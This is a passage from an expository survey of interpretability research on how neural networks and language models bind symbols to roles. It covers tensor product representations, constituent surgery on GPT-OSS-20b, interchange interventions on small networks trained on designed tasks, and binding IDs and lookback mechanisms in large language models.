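In the 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-designed roles but covered many more networks. They trained multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks, standard transformers and *bottleneck* transformers to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. A bottleneck transformer's decoder can read only one vector, so that vector has to contain the whole list. Bidirectional roles worked well for all 12 combinations of architecture and task, with an average accuracy of 0.973 for the bottleneck transformers that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other 11 combinations. A bag of words always did poorly on these tasks.

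The 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles in every combination, which suggests that a formula doesn't win simply by having more roles and so more numbers to adjust. This comparison isn't quite fair, because neighbour roles can't distinguish some lists, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A. An experiment with language models avoids this problem by using lists in which no noun repeats, so knowing each word's predecessor is enough to identify the list. In that experiment, 301 predecessor roles still did substantially worse than 12 bidirectional roles.

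That experiment covered seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. Transformers have no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues analysed the hidden state at the full stop in five layers of each model. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from this hidden state, then gave that transformer the formula's vectors instead.

- For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it reconstructed every sentence from the models' vectors and from the formula's.
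- For lists of three to five nouns, it was typically right more than 85% of the time with the models' vectors, and about as often with the formula's.
- For more complex sentences, it was typically right more than half the time with the models' vectors, and often did much better with the formula's. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96.

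Surprisingly, the approximation works better than the original. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism, the view that networks only approach a symbolic code. On their account, the models' vectors contain a noisy TPR, the reconstructing transformer learns to rely on it, and the formula supplies a clean version. This is plausible, but the formula also starts from the correct sentence. It can therefore restore a word that the model's own vector had almost lost, so the 0.96 does not measure how much the model remembered.

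Roles based on grammar did worse here than roles based on word order, even when McCoy and colleagues trained the transformer to produce a parse tree instead of the sentence. At the full stop, at least, these models seem to store mainly the sequence of words.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) measured how closely the formula matches the vectors in a companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. For small recurrent networks, the formula accounted for about 94% of the variance and produced correct outputs 99.97% of the time, so the remaining 6% hardly affected behaviour. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, it accounted for over 60% of the variance. The contents of the rest are unknown and could matter for other tasks.

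The companion paper also addresses the recurrent networks described earlier, which store an item's position in the size of a vector. A TPR can express such codes if each role is a single number, such as 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. These roles are not linearly independent, so exact linear unbinding fails even though the formula still holds. In their own experiments, Zhang and McCoy similarly found that linear classifiers could not reliably read the items at some positions from the hidden states of recurrent networks, even though those networks' decoders worked almost perfectly with the formula's vectors.

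### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

A separate transformer did the reconstructing in the full-stop experiments, so the results don't show that the language models use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b. They replaced its hidden states at all 25 layers and at every position where the prompt varied between problems, then let the model answer.

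The experiments used six tasks. The table's last two columns give the number of roles in the two strongest schemes, one based on word order and the other on the task's structure.

| Task | Example | Word-order roles | Task-specific roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 | 94 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | From "no polite agents are painters" and "all gamblers are painters", conclude "no gamblers are polite agents" | 1,956 | 1,772 |
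| Code execution | Apply a function that adds "Q" to the front of a list | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" | 993 | 1,130 |
| Present tense | "The detective recognized the tourists" becomes "The detective recognizes the tourists" | 993 | 1,130 |
| Yes/no question | "The professor would visit the musician" becomes "Would the professor visit the musician?" | 1,038 | 1,283 |

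In the task-specific scheme, the vector at each token contains that token and all earlier ones. Each role specifies the structural positions of both the word it describes and the current token. For example, in the vector at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet", "spy" has the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". In the code task, a role can identify the second element of the list y.

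This scheme performed best on all six tasks. GPT-OSS-20b scored 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and more than 0.96 on the rest. Replacing its vectors with the formula's lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so the model seems to combine several role-filler pairs in one vector.

The task-specific scheme had more roles than the word-order scheme on five of the six tasks, which might explain some of its advantage. But it also did better on syllogisms, where it had fewer roles, and on the code task a simpler task-specific scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed the word-order scheme with 1,329.

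### Editing one part of a representation

If an encoding is a sum of role-filler pairs, a researcher should be able to replace one pair and leave the others alone. In the small example, subtracting M ⊗ second from Q M and adding Q ⊗ second gives

```
| 3  1 |  −  | 1  1 |  +  | 2  2 |  =  | 4  2 |
| 4  3 |     | 3  3 |     | 1  1 |     | 2  1 |
```

which is the code for Q Q. Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit as *constituent surgery*. The network supplies the starting vector, and the fitted formula supplies the pairs to subtract and add. Unlike an interchange intervention, the edit doesn't copy anything from a run on another input.

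McCoy and colleagues used constituent surgery to change the fillers and the roles in GPT-OSS-20b. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the filler 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. An edit can also keep a word and change its role. If the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", subtracting "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adding it as an adjective of the object makes the model behave as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such an edit has to change many vectors, because later tokens also contain traces of "clever". When McCoy and colleagues edited only the tokens directly involved, changing fillers still worked almost as well, but changing roles worked much less often.

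Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 0.903. McCoy and colleagues see the failed edits as further evidence that the model is only approximately symbolic. The failures could equally come from the formula, since an imperfect fit or a slightly wrong set of roles would make edits fail even in a perfectly symbolic network.

Moving an adjective changes its place in the word order as well as its grammatical role. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that make the same move in one respect but not in the other:

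- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. It describes the object after the first move and before the second. If only word order mattered, the vectors for either edit should work on either sentence. For this pair, each edit succeeded every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The separation was sometimes weaker with relative clauses. In the weakest case, mismatched edits succeeded 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for matched edits. GPT-OSS-20b evidently represents grammatical structure, but not always separately from word order.

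### Unseen combinations of filler and role

The formula can reduce to a lookup table of role-filler pairs if the filler and role vectors are long enough. Each filler and each role can then have its own vector entry, which lets W give every pair an arbitrary vector. The vectors for "C in third position" and "C in fourth position" could then have nothing in common.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a network whose encoder assigns a random vector to each pair. DISCOVER still approximated it very well, so high accuracy in step 5 doesn't show that a network binds fillers to roles systematically.

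The solution was to leave certain pairs out when fitting the formula. For instance, C might never appear third in the lists used for the fit. If the network combines C and *third* in a regular way, the formula should predict the missing vectors from other lists that contain C and other lists with a third letter. If the network uses arbitrary vectors, the formula can't predict them, and the best strategy is to place the familiar letters and guess where the others go. With n unfamiliar pairs, guessing succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one time in six when n is 3.

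The formula failed completely on the network with random pair vectors whenever a list contained unseen pairs. It did much better than guessing on almost all the trained networks. The exceptions were transformers that interleaved lists, GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, and the first layer of some language models.

This success depended on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues added when fitting the formula. The penalty favors filler and role vectors that use as few dimensions as possible, which makes the lookup-table solution harder to reach. In preliminary runs on three language models' full-stop vectors, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty changes only the formula, so it can't have created the regularity in the networks. But these results show that a fit without the penalty can find the lookup table even when a systematic solution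 exists.

The networks themselves had no such gaps in their training, which matters because networks often fail on combinations they have never encountered. McCoy and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true by analogy with word2vec, an early model that stores an independent vector for each word. Training can arrange these vectors so that king − man + woman is close to queen. But if "queen" never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector into the right place. Similarly, a network could have regular codes only for the combinations it was trained on.

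### What a good fit leaves open

A formula with a rich role scheme can also fit a network that uses a simpler one. For example, if a network uses only left-to-right positions, the bidirectional formula can still fit it perfectly by giving the same vector to all roles with the same number of letters to the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, but their hypothesis is that the networks use some TPR, and any close approximation is enough for that. To identify the actual roles, they would have had to simplify the formula until further cuts reduced its accuracy, which they did not attempt. The concern applies especially to GPT-OSS-20b, because they used the same roles for all 25 layers, although the layers probably encode different things.

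With suitable vectors and a suitable W, the TPR formula covers all the major schemes that researchers have proposed for binding symbols in vectors. McCoy and colleagues accept this breadth because they are committed only to what the schemes share, which is using multiplication to bind and addition to combine.

A more serious worry is that the experimenters supply the roles. For GPT-OSS-20b, a hand-written parser determines which noun is the subject, or which list belongs to the variable y, before the formula produces any numbers, so some of the symbolic work takes place outside the network. McCoy and colleagues reply that they chose this deliberately, because it is easier to study how networks encode structure when there is little doubt about what the networks encode. They add that the SCAN study had already shown that the roles can be learned, and that reasonable role schemes often fail,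 so success isn't automatic. These are good answers for the lists of letters. For GPT-OSS-20b, the edits that separate grammar from word order are better evidence than the fit, because their success depends on a distinction that the model itself has to make.

Even a perfect account of the representations would not explain the operations performed on them. For 7 + −6 × 3, the formula contains the digits, signs and operators, but it has no filler for −18, the product a person would work out first. GPT-OSS-20b still computes the answer with its own weights, at positions after those the formula replaces. McCoy and colleagues say they do not explain how networks produce TPRs or what later layers do with them.

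The gap matters for Marcus's question because symbol manipulation requires general operations as well as bindings. Suppose a network encodes the pair (3, 7) as a TPR, with 3 bound to a and 7 bound to b, and a later layer looks up the answer in the 100-row table. DISCOVER would fit the encodings perfectly. Replacing the 3 with a 9 would also give the right answer for (9, 7), because the table has a row for that pair.

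A single table cannot cover longer inputs, because there are more than 300 million lists of six letters and the list-reversing networks learned from 50,000 examples. But a network could unbind each position and then use a small table with 26 rows to output the letter. Its bindings would be systematic, but its copying would still depend on learning each letter separately, as in the networks that Marcus trained in 1998.

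## Interventions on small networks trained on symbolic tasks

An algorithm produces intermediate results, such as the −18 in 7 + −6 × 3, but a formula fitted to a network's encoding of its input doesn't contain them. To look for them, researchers often train a small network on a task they designed, so they know which algorithms solve it and what each one computes along the way. These algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary input, but they imply different outputs when part of the network's hidden state is replaced with state from another input.

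### Two pairs of objects

In their first experiment with DAS, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the task in which the answer is True if both pairs of objects match or neither does. Each object was a random vector, and the test used objects that had never appeared in training. The network got every answer right, so it can't have relied on a table of familiar objects. Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms that all solve the task:

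- *Both relations* works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.
- *Left relation* works out only whether the left pair matches and leaves the rest to the final step.
- *First object* passes on the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step.

The table gives IIA (chance is 0.50) for a network with 16 units per layer. The last column gives the best first-layer result when each variable had to occupy its own units.

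| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, no rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Left relation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The network had presumably combined the two relations by the second layer, so neither was left to swap. The left-relation algorithm is compatible with the first, because a network that computes both relations also computes the left one. It scored 0.99 in a network with 32 units per layer.

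These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs of inputs that DAS used to fit the rotation. Reusing the pairs is less of a concern here than it would be with little data, because there were 640,000 pairs and the rotation was only 16 by 16. In small untrained networks, DAS did no better than chance.

Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the variable for the left pair held the result of the comparison or the two objects themselves, to be compared later. They searched its subspace for the identity of the first object and got 0.51. So the network seems to have kept the result and dropped the objects, at least when the search is limited to rotations. Sutter and colleagues later questioned that restriction in a reanalysis with nonlinear maps.

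The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text before this second task. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the direction. DAS found a perfect match (IIA of 1.00) with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. But within the representation matched to the second variable, the search for word identity scored up to 0.98. That representation stored the two words rather than the relation between them. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore doesn't prove that the network has already computed it.

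### Following a chain of assignments

The equality task has four fixed places for its objects and no named variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs that bind names to values. Here is a shortened program in their format:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#f:
```

The last line is a query for the value of f. Line 6 sets f to e, line 4 sets e to d, and line 3 sets d to 2, so the answer is 2 after three steps. The lines for a, b and c form a distractor chain that ends in 1. If the last line were `#c:`, the answer would be 1.

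The programs in the experiment had 16 assignments and a query, with single letters as variables and single digits as values. Finding the answer took one to four steps. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and its training data was 450,000 programs, with no ordinary text or code. Its accuracy rose in three phases, which also appeared in five more runs with different random seeds.

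| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | The number on line 1 or 2 is a good guess |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

The guess in the second phase worked because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. The first line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and their procedure was much more likely to extend chains that were already long, so long chains tended to start near the top. In this phase the network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. In the program above, it would probably have answered 1.

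Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose an explanation for why networks learn surface patterns first and then acquire binding abruptly. The training signal that would raise an attention head's score for a token is proportional to the attention the token already receives. If a head puts 99.9% of its attention on a token that helps with an easy pattern, the correct token gets at most 0.1%, and almost no training signal. Learning stalls until the head's attention becomes less concentrated. After that, more attention to the correct token strengthens its training signal, which raises the attention further. Zhao and Du saw attention shift in this way in a small transformer trained on synthetic code. They did not study Wu and colleagues' network, so the explanation remains a conjecture for that network.

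### How the value reaches the query

To trace the answer through the network, Wu and colleagues made a second version of each program with a different number at the start of the chain. In the example, line 3 might become `d = 7`. They used this version as the source for interchange interventions on the residual stream, one position and layer at a time. If the network then answers 7, its answer depends on the residual stream at that position and layer.

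The number moved forward along the chain. In the example, it would go from the 2 on line 3 to the d on line 4, then to the e on line 6, the f in the query and finally the colon, where the network gives its answer. The first move depended mainly on one head in layer 6 and one in layer 7, and the next two on heads in layers 7, 8 and 9. Three heads in layer 11 moved the number to the colon. One head in layer 8 took part in the second and third moves, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each step.

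A person would probably start from f and work backwards. The transformer can't do that by revising earlier lines, because each position can read only the positions before it. Its computation on line 4 is the same whether the last line queries f or c. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs, but the input before the query doesn't show which ones those are.

Their suggestion came partly from training linear classifiers to read the values of all 26 variables from the vector at the end of a line. The best classifier got only 31% of the assigned values right, as one would expect if the bindings are spread over many positions, each holding the binding made on its own line.

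The vector at the end of line 4 would contain both the name e and the number 2, and a head working on line 6 could find the vector by its name and copy the number. In this sense, the residual stream serves as addressable memory. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the number directions between programs had the expected effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time.

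The evidence is incomplete for the longest chains, which have four steps. The interventions could not locate the number after the second assignment, although the network still answered correctly. The network may store copies of the number in several places, in which case changing one would not be enough to change its answer.

Wu and colleagues also withheld 10% of the combinations of variable and number from training, and the network handled them as well as the rest. This is good evidence that the network stores variable names and their values separately. However, every letter and digit appeared in training, so the network may have learned to copy each of the ten digits individually.

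### The shortcut that stayed

Once the network could follow chains, it dropped its early guess for line 2 but kept the one for line 1. When the answer was on line 1 and more than one step away, the network moved the number directly to the colon in the first layer, without passing it along the chain. Interventions on this route succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout the rest of training. The general mechanism overrides this shortcut when the two give different answers.

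This makes no visible difference on programs of the usual length, but Wu and colleagues also tested programs with 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, supposedly the easy case, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The network therefore mixes two procedures, and the description "it follows the chain" is wrong for a large, identifiable class of programs.

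The network also did well on chains of up to 13 steps if the answer was not on the first two lines, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of a systematic solution. This sign would be weaker if the programs had the usual 16 assignments, because a chain of 13 leaves only three other lines, and so at most four numbers to choose from. The mechanism Wu and colleagues describe moves a value about one step per layer, mostly between layers 6 and 9. These are too few layers for 13 steps, so something else must contribute to these answers.

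### One adder for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition problems in which either operand could be a number or a variable. One example is "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", which requires looking up the value of b and adding 19 to get 36. Addition was modulo 59, so sums wrapped around to 0 at 59.

The first layer adds each variable's name to the position of its assigned number and brings the operands to the position that will give the answer. In the second layer, that position retrieves the numbers whose names match, and the feedforward block then adds them. The vector entering this block was nearly the same for "b + 19" with b set to 17 as for "17 + 19", so the block can add numbers the same way whether they were written directly or assigned to variables. Exoo and colleagues also ran the addition part on its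 own for every pair of numbers, and it was right 99.94% of the time.

This is close to what Marcus meant by an operation defined over a variable. The network got 99.6% of problems right when the first operand was a variable that had never appeared in that position during training. It also got 99.4% right on pairs of numbers it had never added in any form, which rules out a plain table of sums. The adder represents numbers as points on waves of different frequencies, a method that suits addition modulo 59 but looks nothing like school arithmetic. The detailed analysis covers one training run, and similarity between vectors is weaker evidence than an intervention, but the isolated adder's accuracy makes up for much of that.

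### Networks that count and networks that recount

The symbols in these tasks include the values that the network has to handle. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, chose a task in which numbers are never written down. The network reads some items, then a trigger, and has to produce the same number of responses before an end marker:

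D D D T R R R end

The number of items ranged from 1 to 20, and training left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. Grant and colleagues compared three programs:

- *Up-down* has one counter, which goes up with each D and down with each R, and a variable that records whether T has appeared. It stops when the counter returns to 0.
- *Up-up* has separate counters for D and R and stops when they are equal.
- *Recount* has no running total. At every step it goes back over the whole sequence, counts each D as 1 and each R as −1, and adds them up.

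Suppose a network has read D T R and is about to stop. If it runs the up-down program, its counter is at 0. Replacing that counter with the one from a network that has just read D D D should make the first network produce three more responses. Grant and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if every remaining token was correct.

The experiments used two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which carry all their memory in a single state. The items and responses were different tokens in one version of the task and the same token in another. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with rotations.

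| Network and task | Up-down counter | Up-up, item counter | Up-up, response counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LSTM, different tokens | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GRU, same token | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, same token | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

With different tokens, both networks behave as if they keep one counter that goes up and then down, though neither was given number words or a counting procedure. The counter is spread over many units. In a small LSTM, two of the 20 units seemed to track the count closely, but swapping both worked only 40% of the time.

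The GRUs that used the same token for both purposes fit neither program. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the hidden state as well as rotate it. The scores for these GRUs rose to 0.99 for the up-down counter and about 0.98 for both up-up counters. The up-down counter is the difference between the two up-up counters, so a map that can define one variable partly in terms of another can make either program fit. A high score with such a map therefore doesn't identify the program. The map still couldn't make every program fit, since a third program, which moves along a fixed scale in steps of varying size, reached only 0.89.

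Even the good counters were less exact than an integer in a computer. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, and the failure rate changed fairly smoothly with both size and distance. People comparing numbers show similar effects. Grant and colleagues call such variables *graded* or *symbol-like*. Small counts are more common in training, because a network that counts to 20 passes through 3 on the way, and this extra practice may explain part of the pattern. The examples used to fit the rotation had the same imbalance, so the measurement itself may have caused some of the failures.

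Two-layer transformers solved the task differently. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state after the first layer at the latest position with one from another sequence. In a recurrent network this would replace the count, but the transformers continued from the original count 96% of the time. They evidently recomputed the count from the sequence at each step. The value assigned to each token in the recount program had an IIA of 0.80. The IIA rose to 0.94 in transformers trained with filler tokens, which made position a poor guide to the count, so those trained without fillers probably relied partly on position.

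Attention is well suited to recounting. If each D counts as +1 and each R as −1, then with equal weights three Ds and two Rs average (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2. One more R brings the average to 0, and the sequence should end. Grant and colleagues added or removed a single token's contribution to this calculation in a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified task, and the end marker moved as predicted every time.

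A two-layer transformer could not have counted to 20 by keeping a running total. Each position would need the total from the position before it, and a transformer can pass such a result along only one step per attention layer. This limit applies to hidden states, so a model can get around it by writing its running total into the text.

### Testing a program that theory supplies

In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) took their candidate programs from a proof, whereas researchers in the experiments so far devised their own. The programs are written in B-RASP, a version of the language RASP in which every intermediate value is true or false. The proof, from earlier theoretical work, shows which tasks a transformer can solve with B-RASP programs if each attention head attends to exactly one position. Ordinary transformers spread their attention across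 positions, and the proof does not cover what they learn in training.

The task was to add 1 to a binary number. For each digit of the answer, the program has three steps:

```
bit    = the digit at the same place in the input
carry  = 1 if every digit to its right is 1, otherwise 0
output = 1 if bit and carry differ, otherwise 0
```

For example, adding 1 to 0011 (3) gives 0100 (4). The last digit has nothing to its right, so its carry is 1 by convention, and it changes from 1 to 0. The third digit also has a carry of 1 and changes from 1 to 0. The second digit has a carry of 1 and changes from 0 to 1. The first digit has a 0 to its right, so its carry is 0 and it stays 0.

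Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on numbers with 8 to 24 digits. The program reads the bit with attention and computes the other two variables at a single position, so they predicted that the bit would appear after an attention block and the others after feedforward blocks. The table shows IIA for 16-digit numbers, with chance at 0.50.

| After | Bit | Carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
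| First attention block | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| First feedforward block | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Second attention block | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Second feedforward block | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each variable scored highest where the program puts it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the last step with a wrong one, such as "1 if bit and carry are both 1", the output score dropped to 0.52. Untrained networks scored 0.50 or 0.51 on each variable. Classifiers could read each variable from the hidden state with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the classifier's direction gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82, so information can be present in a direction that the network doesn't use.

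The bit and carry results matter most, because any network that answers correctly must contain the output by its last block. The 0.92 for the carry in the bottom row is hard to explain. Only a linear readout remains at that point, and it can't combine a new carry with the old bit as the last step requires. With the one-dimensional swap that Lu and colleagues describe, such a readout could get at most about 75% of these cases right.

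All the transformers scored 100% on numbers they had not trained on, but the test could also have missed errors on long carries. Only about one random number in 65,536 ends in sixteen 1s, and the 24-digit test set had about 25,000 numbers. A network that lost the carry after sixteen places would probably have passed, much as someone who computes quus can pass a test of addition. The same shortage of examples affects swaps that change the carry into the leading digits.

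For the 16-digit task, the network had memorised its training set by step 1,800 but did not handle new numbers reliably until about step 18,600. The variables emerged late in this interval, first the bit, then the carry, then the output. In Grant and colleagues' GRUs, the counter also appeared together with accuracy on the task. In Li and Webb's networks, however, accuracy was high long before edits to the abstract pattern began to work. Good performance on new examples can evidently come before the symbolic mechanism or along with it.

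Recurrent networks of the same size failed, with the best getting 71% of 8-digit numbers right and 1% of 24-digit numbers. Lu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that such networks need a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of digits. But 24 units that are each on or off can represent all of the roughly 16.8 million values of a 24-digit binary number. The LSTM had 223 units, which is enough for the task, so it failed because training did not find a solution that the architecture can express.

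### What control over the task buys

Designed tasks let researchers explain a failure as well as detect it. Wu and colleagues could trace the line-1 shortcut to their own program generator, and Grant and colleagues could add filler tokens to test whether a transformer was using position. With text from the internet, nobody knows every regularity a network might exploit or every algorithm that would produce the right answer.

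Control over the training data can also make a network more likely to learn a symbolic mechanism. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues generated programs in simpler ways, and their models solved the task using surface patterns instead of learning to track variable bindings. They then adjusted the generator until such patterns were no longer enough. Natural text contains some problems that require tracking bindings and many that can be solved with a good guess, so a network trained on it may have a general mechanism for some uses of variables and shortcuts for others.

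These findings also may not extend to larger networks. The networks in these studies each learned one task and had ample capacity for it, while a language model has to fit an enormous number of skills into the same hidden states. Lu and colleagues leave open whether each variable would still occupy a single clean direction in a larger network with many tasks. Grant and colleagues think that networks tend to conform to simple symbolic programs in narrow settings, but they doubt that such programs could fully account for language. BERT's record of "taxi" and "car" is consistent with their doubt, although one model on one task can't settle the question.

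## Interventions on large language models

Language models easily answer questions like "The jam is in box Z, the pen is in box Q. Which box is the jam in?", even though they couldn't have learned where this jam is from their training text. The link between *jam* and Z must therefore be in the hidden states that a model computes as it reads the prompt, not in its weights, and researchers can edit those states. These models learned from ordinary text, so it is much less clear which algorithms to look for than in models trained on a designed task. The leading candidates have changed since 2023.

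### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with a matching label, a *binding ID*, by adding a vector to each. For the jam prompt, the hidden states would be:

```
at "jam":  jam + item label 1      at "Z":  Z + box label 1
at "pen":  pen + item label 2      at "Q":  Q + box label 2
```

The labels don't depend on what the pairs contain. To answer the question, the model finds the box whose label goes with the label on *jam*. Addition failed for *cats chase dogs* because all the words shared one vector. Here each token has its own vector, which has to hold only one word and one label. (The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to language models uses multiplication because it packs several words into one vector.)

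Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-30B, with prompts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. They averaged the hidden states at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average at the first country. Because the countries varied across prompts, their own vectors should cancel out and leave only the difference between the two labels. In the jam prompt, adding this difference to the state at Z and subtracting it from the state at Q should exchange the boxes' labels, and the model should then answer as if the jam were in Q. The table shows how often LLaMA still gave the original answer after these edits.

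| Question about | No edit | Countries' labels exchanged | People's labels exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model that was guessing would score about 0.50, so the scores near zero mean that LLaMA reliably gave the other person's answer. Exchanging both sets of labels made the pairs match again and restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

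The labels also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added labels estimated from other prompts. Accuracy rose to 0.88 with labels from the same task, 0.80 with labels from a task about fruits, and 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes. With random vectors, it was 0.31. A label that works for countries, fruits and shapes is hard to explain as a memorised association. But one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

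The labels are less discrete than the indices in a program. Vectors partway between two labels also worked as labels, and the model confused pairs whose labels were too close together. In Li and Webb's small networks, binding labels depended on the training data, much as the ABA and ABB patterns did. Exchanging the labels redirected the answer 100% of the time in networks trained with a large vocabulary, but only 23% of the time when the vocabulary had five tokens. The rate also reached 100% in a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention.

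Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's information about token positions so that the two countries in effect swapped places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. So once a label is in place, the model doesn't need the token's position to use it. The label could still have come from the order in which the pairs appeared, because "label 1" always belonged to the first pair.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B uses labels to answer questions about characters' beliefs. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The labels, called *ordering IDs*, record whether a character, container or drink came first or second.

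The mechanism they found resembles the use of a pointer in a computer program. A pointer is a value that says where to find another value. In a *lookback*, the model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the *address*, sits next to some useful content, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. When an attention head matches the pointer with the address, it brings the payload forward. For the jam prompt, the steps would be:

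1. The state at *jam* receives the label "first item", and the state at Z receives the label "first box".
2. Attention copies "first item" to the position of Z. It is now an address, with "first box" as its payload.
3. When *jam* appears again in the question, the model sends a copy of "first item" to the last position, as a pointer.
4. A head at the last position matches this pointer with the address at Z and retrieves "first box".
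5. "First box" then serves as a pointer in a second lookback, which retrieves the letter Z itself.

It helps to store addresses that work for any later question, because the model processes the statements before it reaches the question.

To find out whether the last position holds a pointer or the answer itself, Prakash and colleagues ran an interchange intervention in which the two give different results. With boxes in place of drinks, it looks like this:

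- Base: "The jam is in box Z, the pen is in box Q. Which box is the jam in?"
- Source: "The pen is in box W, the jam is in box R. Which box is the jam in?"

The answer is Z in the base run and R in the source run. Suppose we copy the state at the last position from the source run into the base run. If that state contains the answer, the model should output R. If it contains the pointer "second box", the model should output Q, which is the answer to neither prompt. In the drink stories, edits at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced the equivalent of Q, and edits after layer 56 produced the equivalent of R. The model evidently follows the pointer somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

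In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues exchanged the labels at the characters and containers. This changed both copies, the address and the pointer, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same. When the team also froze the states at the drinks, which hold the addresses, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink. This result would be hard to explain if the model simply carried the name of the drink forward.

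Sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" appear to involve a third lookback, which lets the model add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. In layers 24 to 31, editing only the sentence about observation or only the later question had no effect. Editing both changed the answer, which would be expected if one contains an address and the other a pointer.

Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. Each experiment used 80 stories with questions that the model answered correctly. Every story had only two characters and two containers, so the model needed to distinguish only "first" from "second".

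### Three ways to find the box

Longer lists are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone could not explain how models retrieve the answer. They describe three mechanisms, which differ in what the last position holds just before retrieval:

- The *positional* mechanism holds the group's place in the list, such as "first".
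- The *lexical* mechanism holds the word in the question, *jam*, and finds the box that goes with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism holds a pointer to the answer's own token, Z.

The reflexive mechanism makes more sense for the question "What is in box Z?" than for the question whose answer is Z, where it sounds circular because a model that can point to Z seems to have the answer already. Attention only reaches backwards, so the state at *jam* can't include the letter Z, which comes later. A search for the letter would therefore find the token Z but not *jam*. However, the model can store a pointer to *jam* at the position of Z. When Z appears in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to *jam*.

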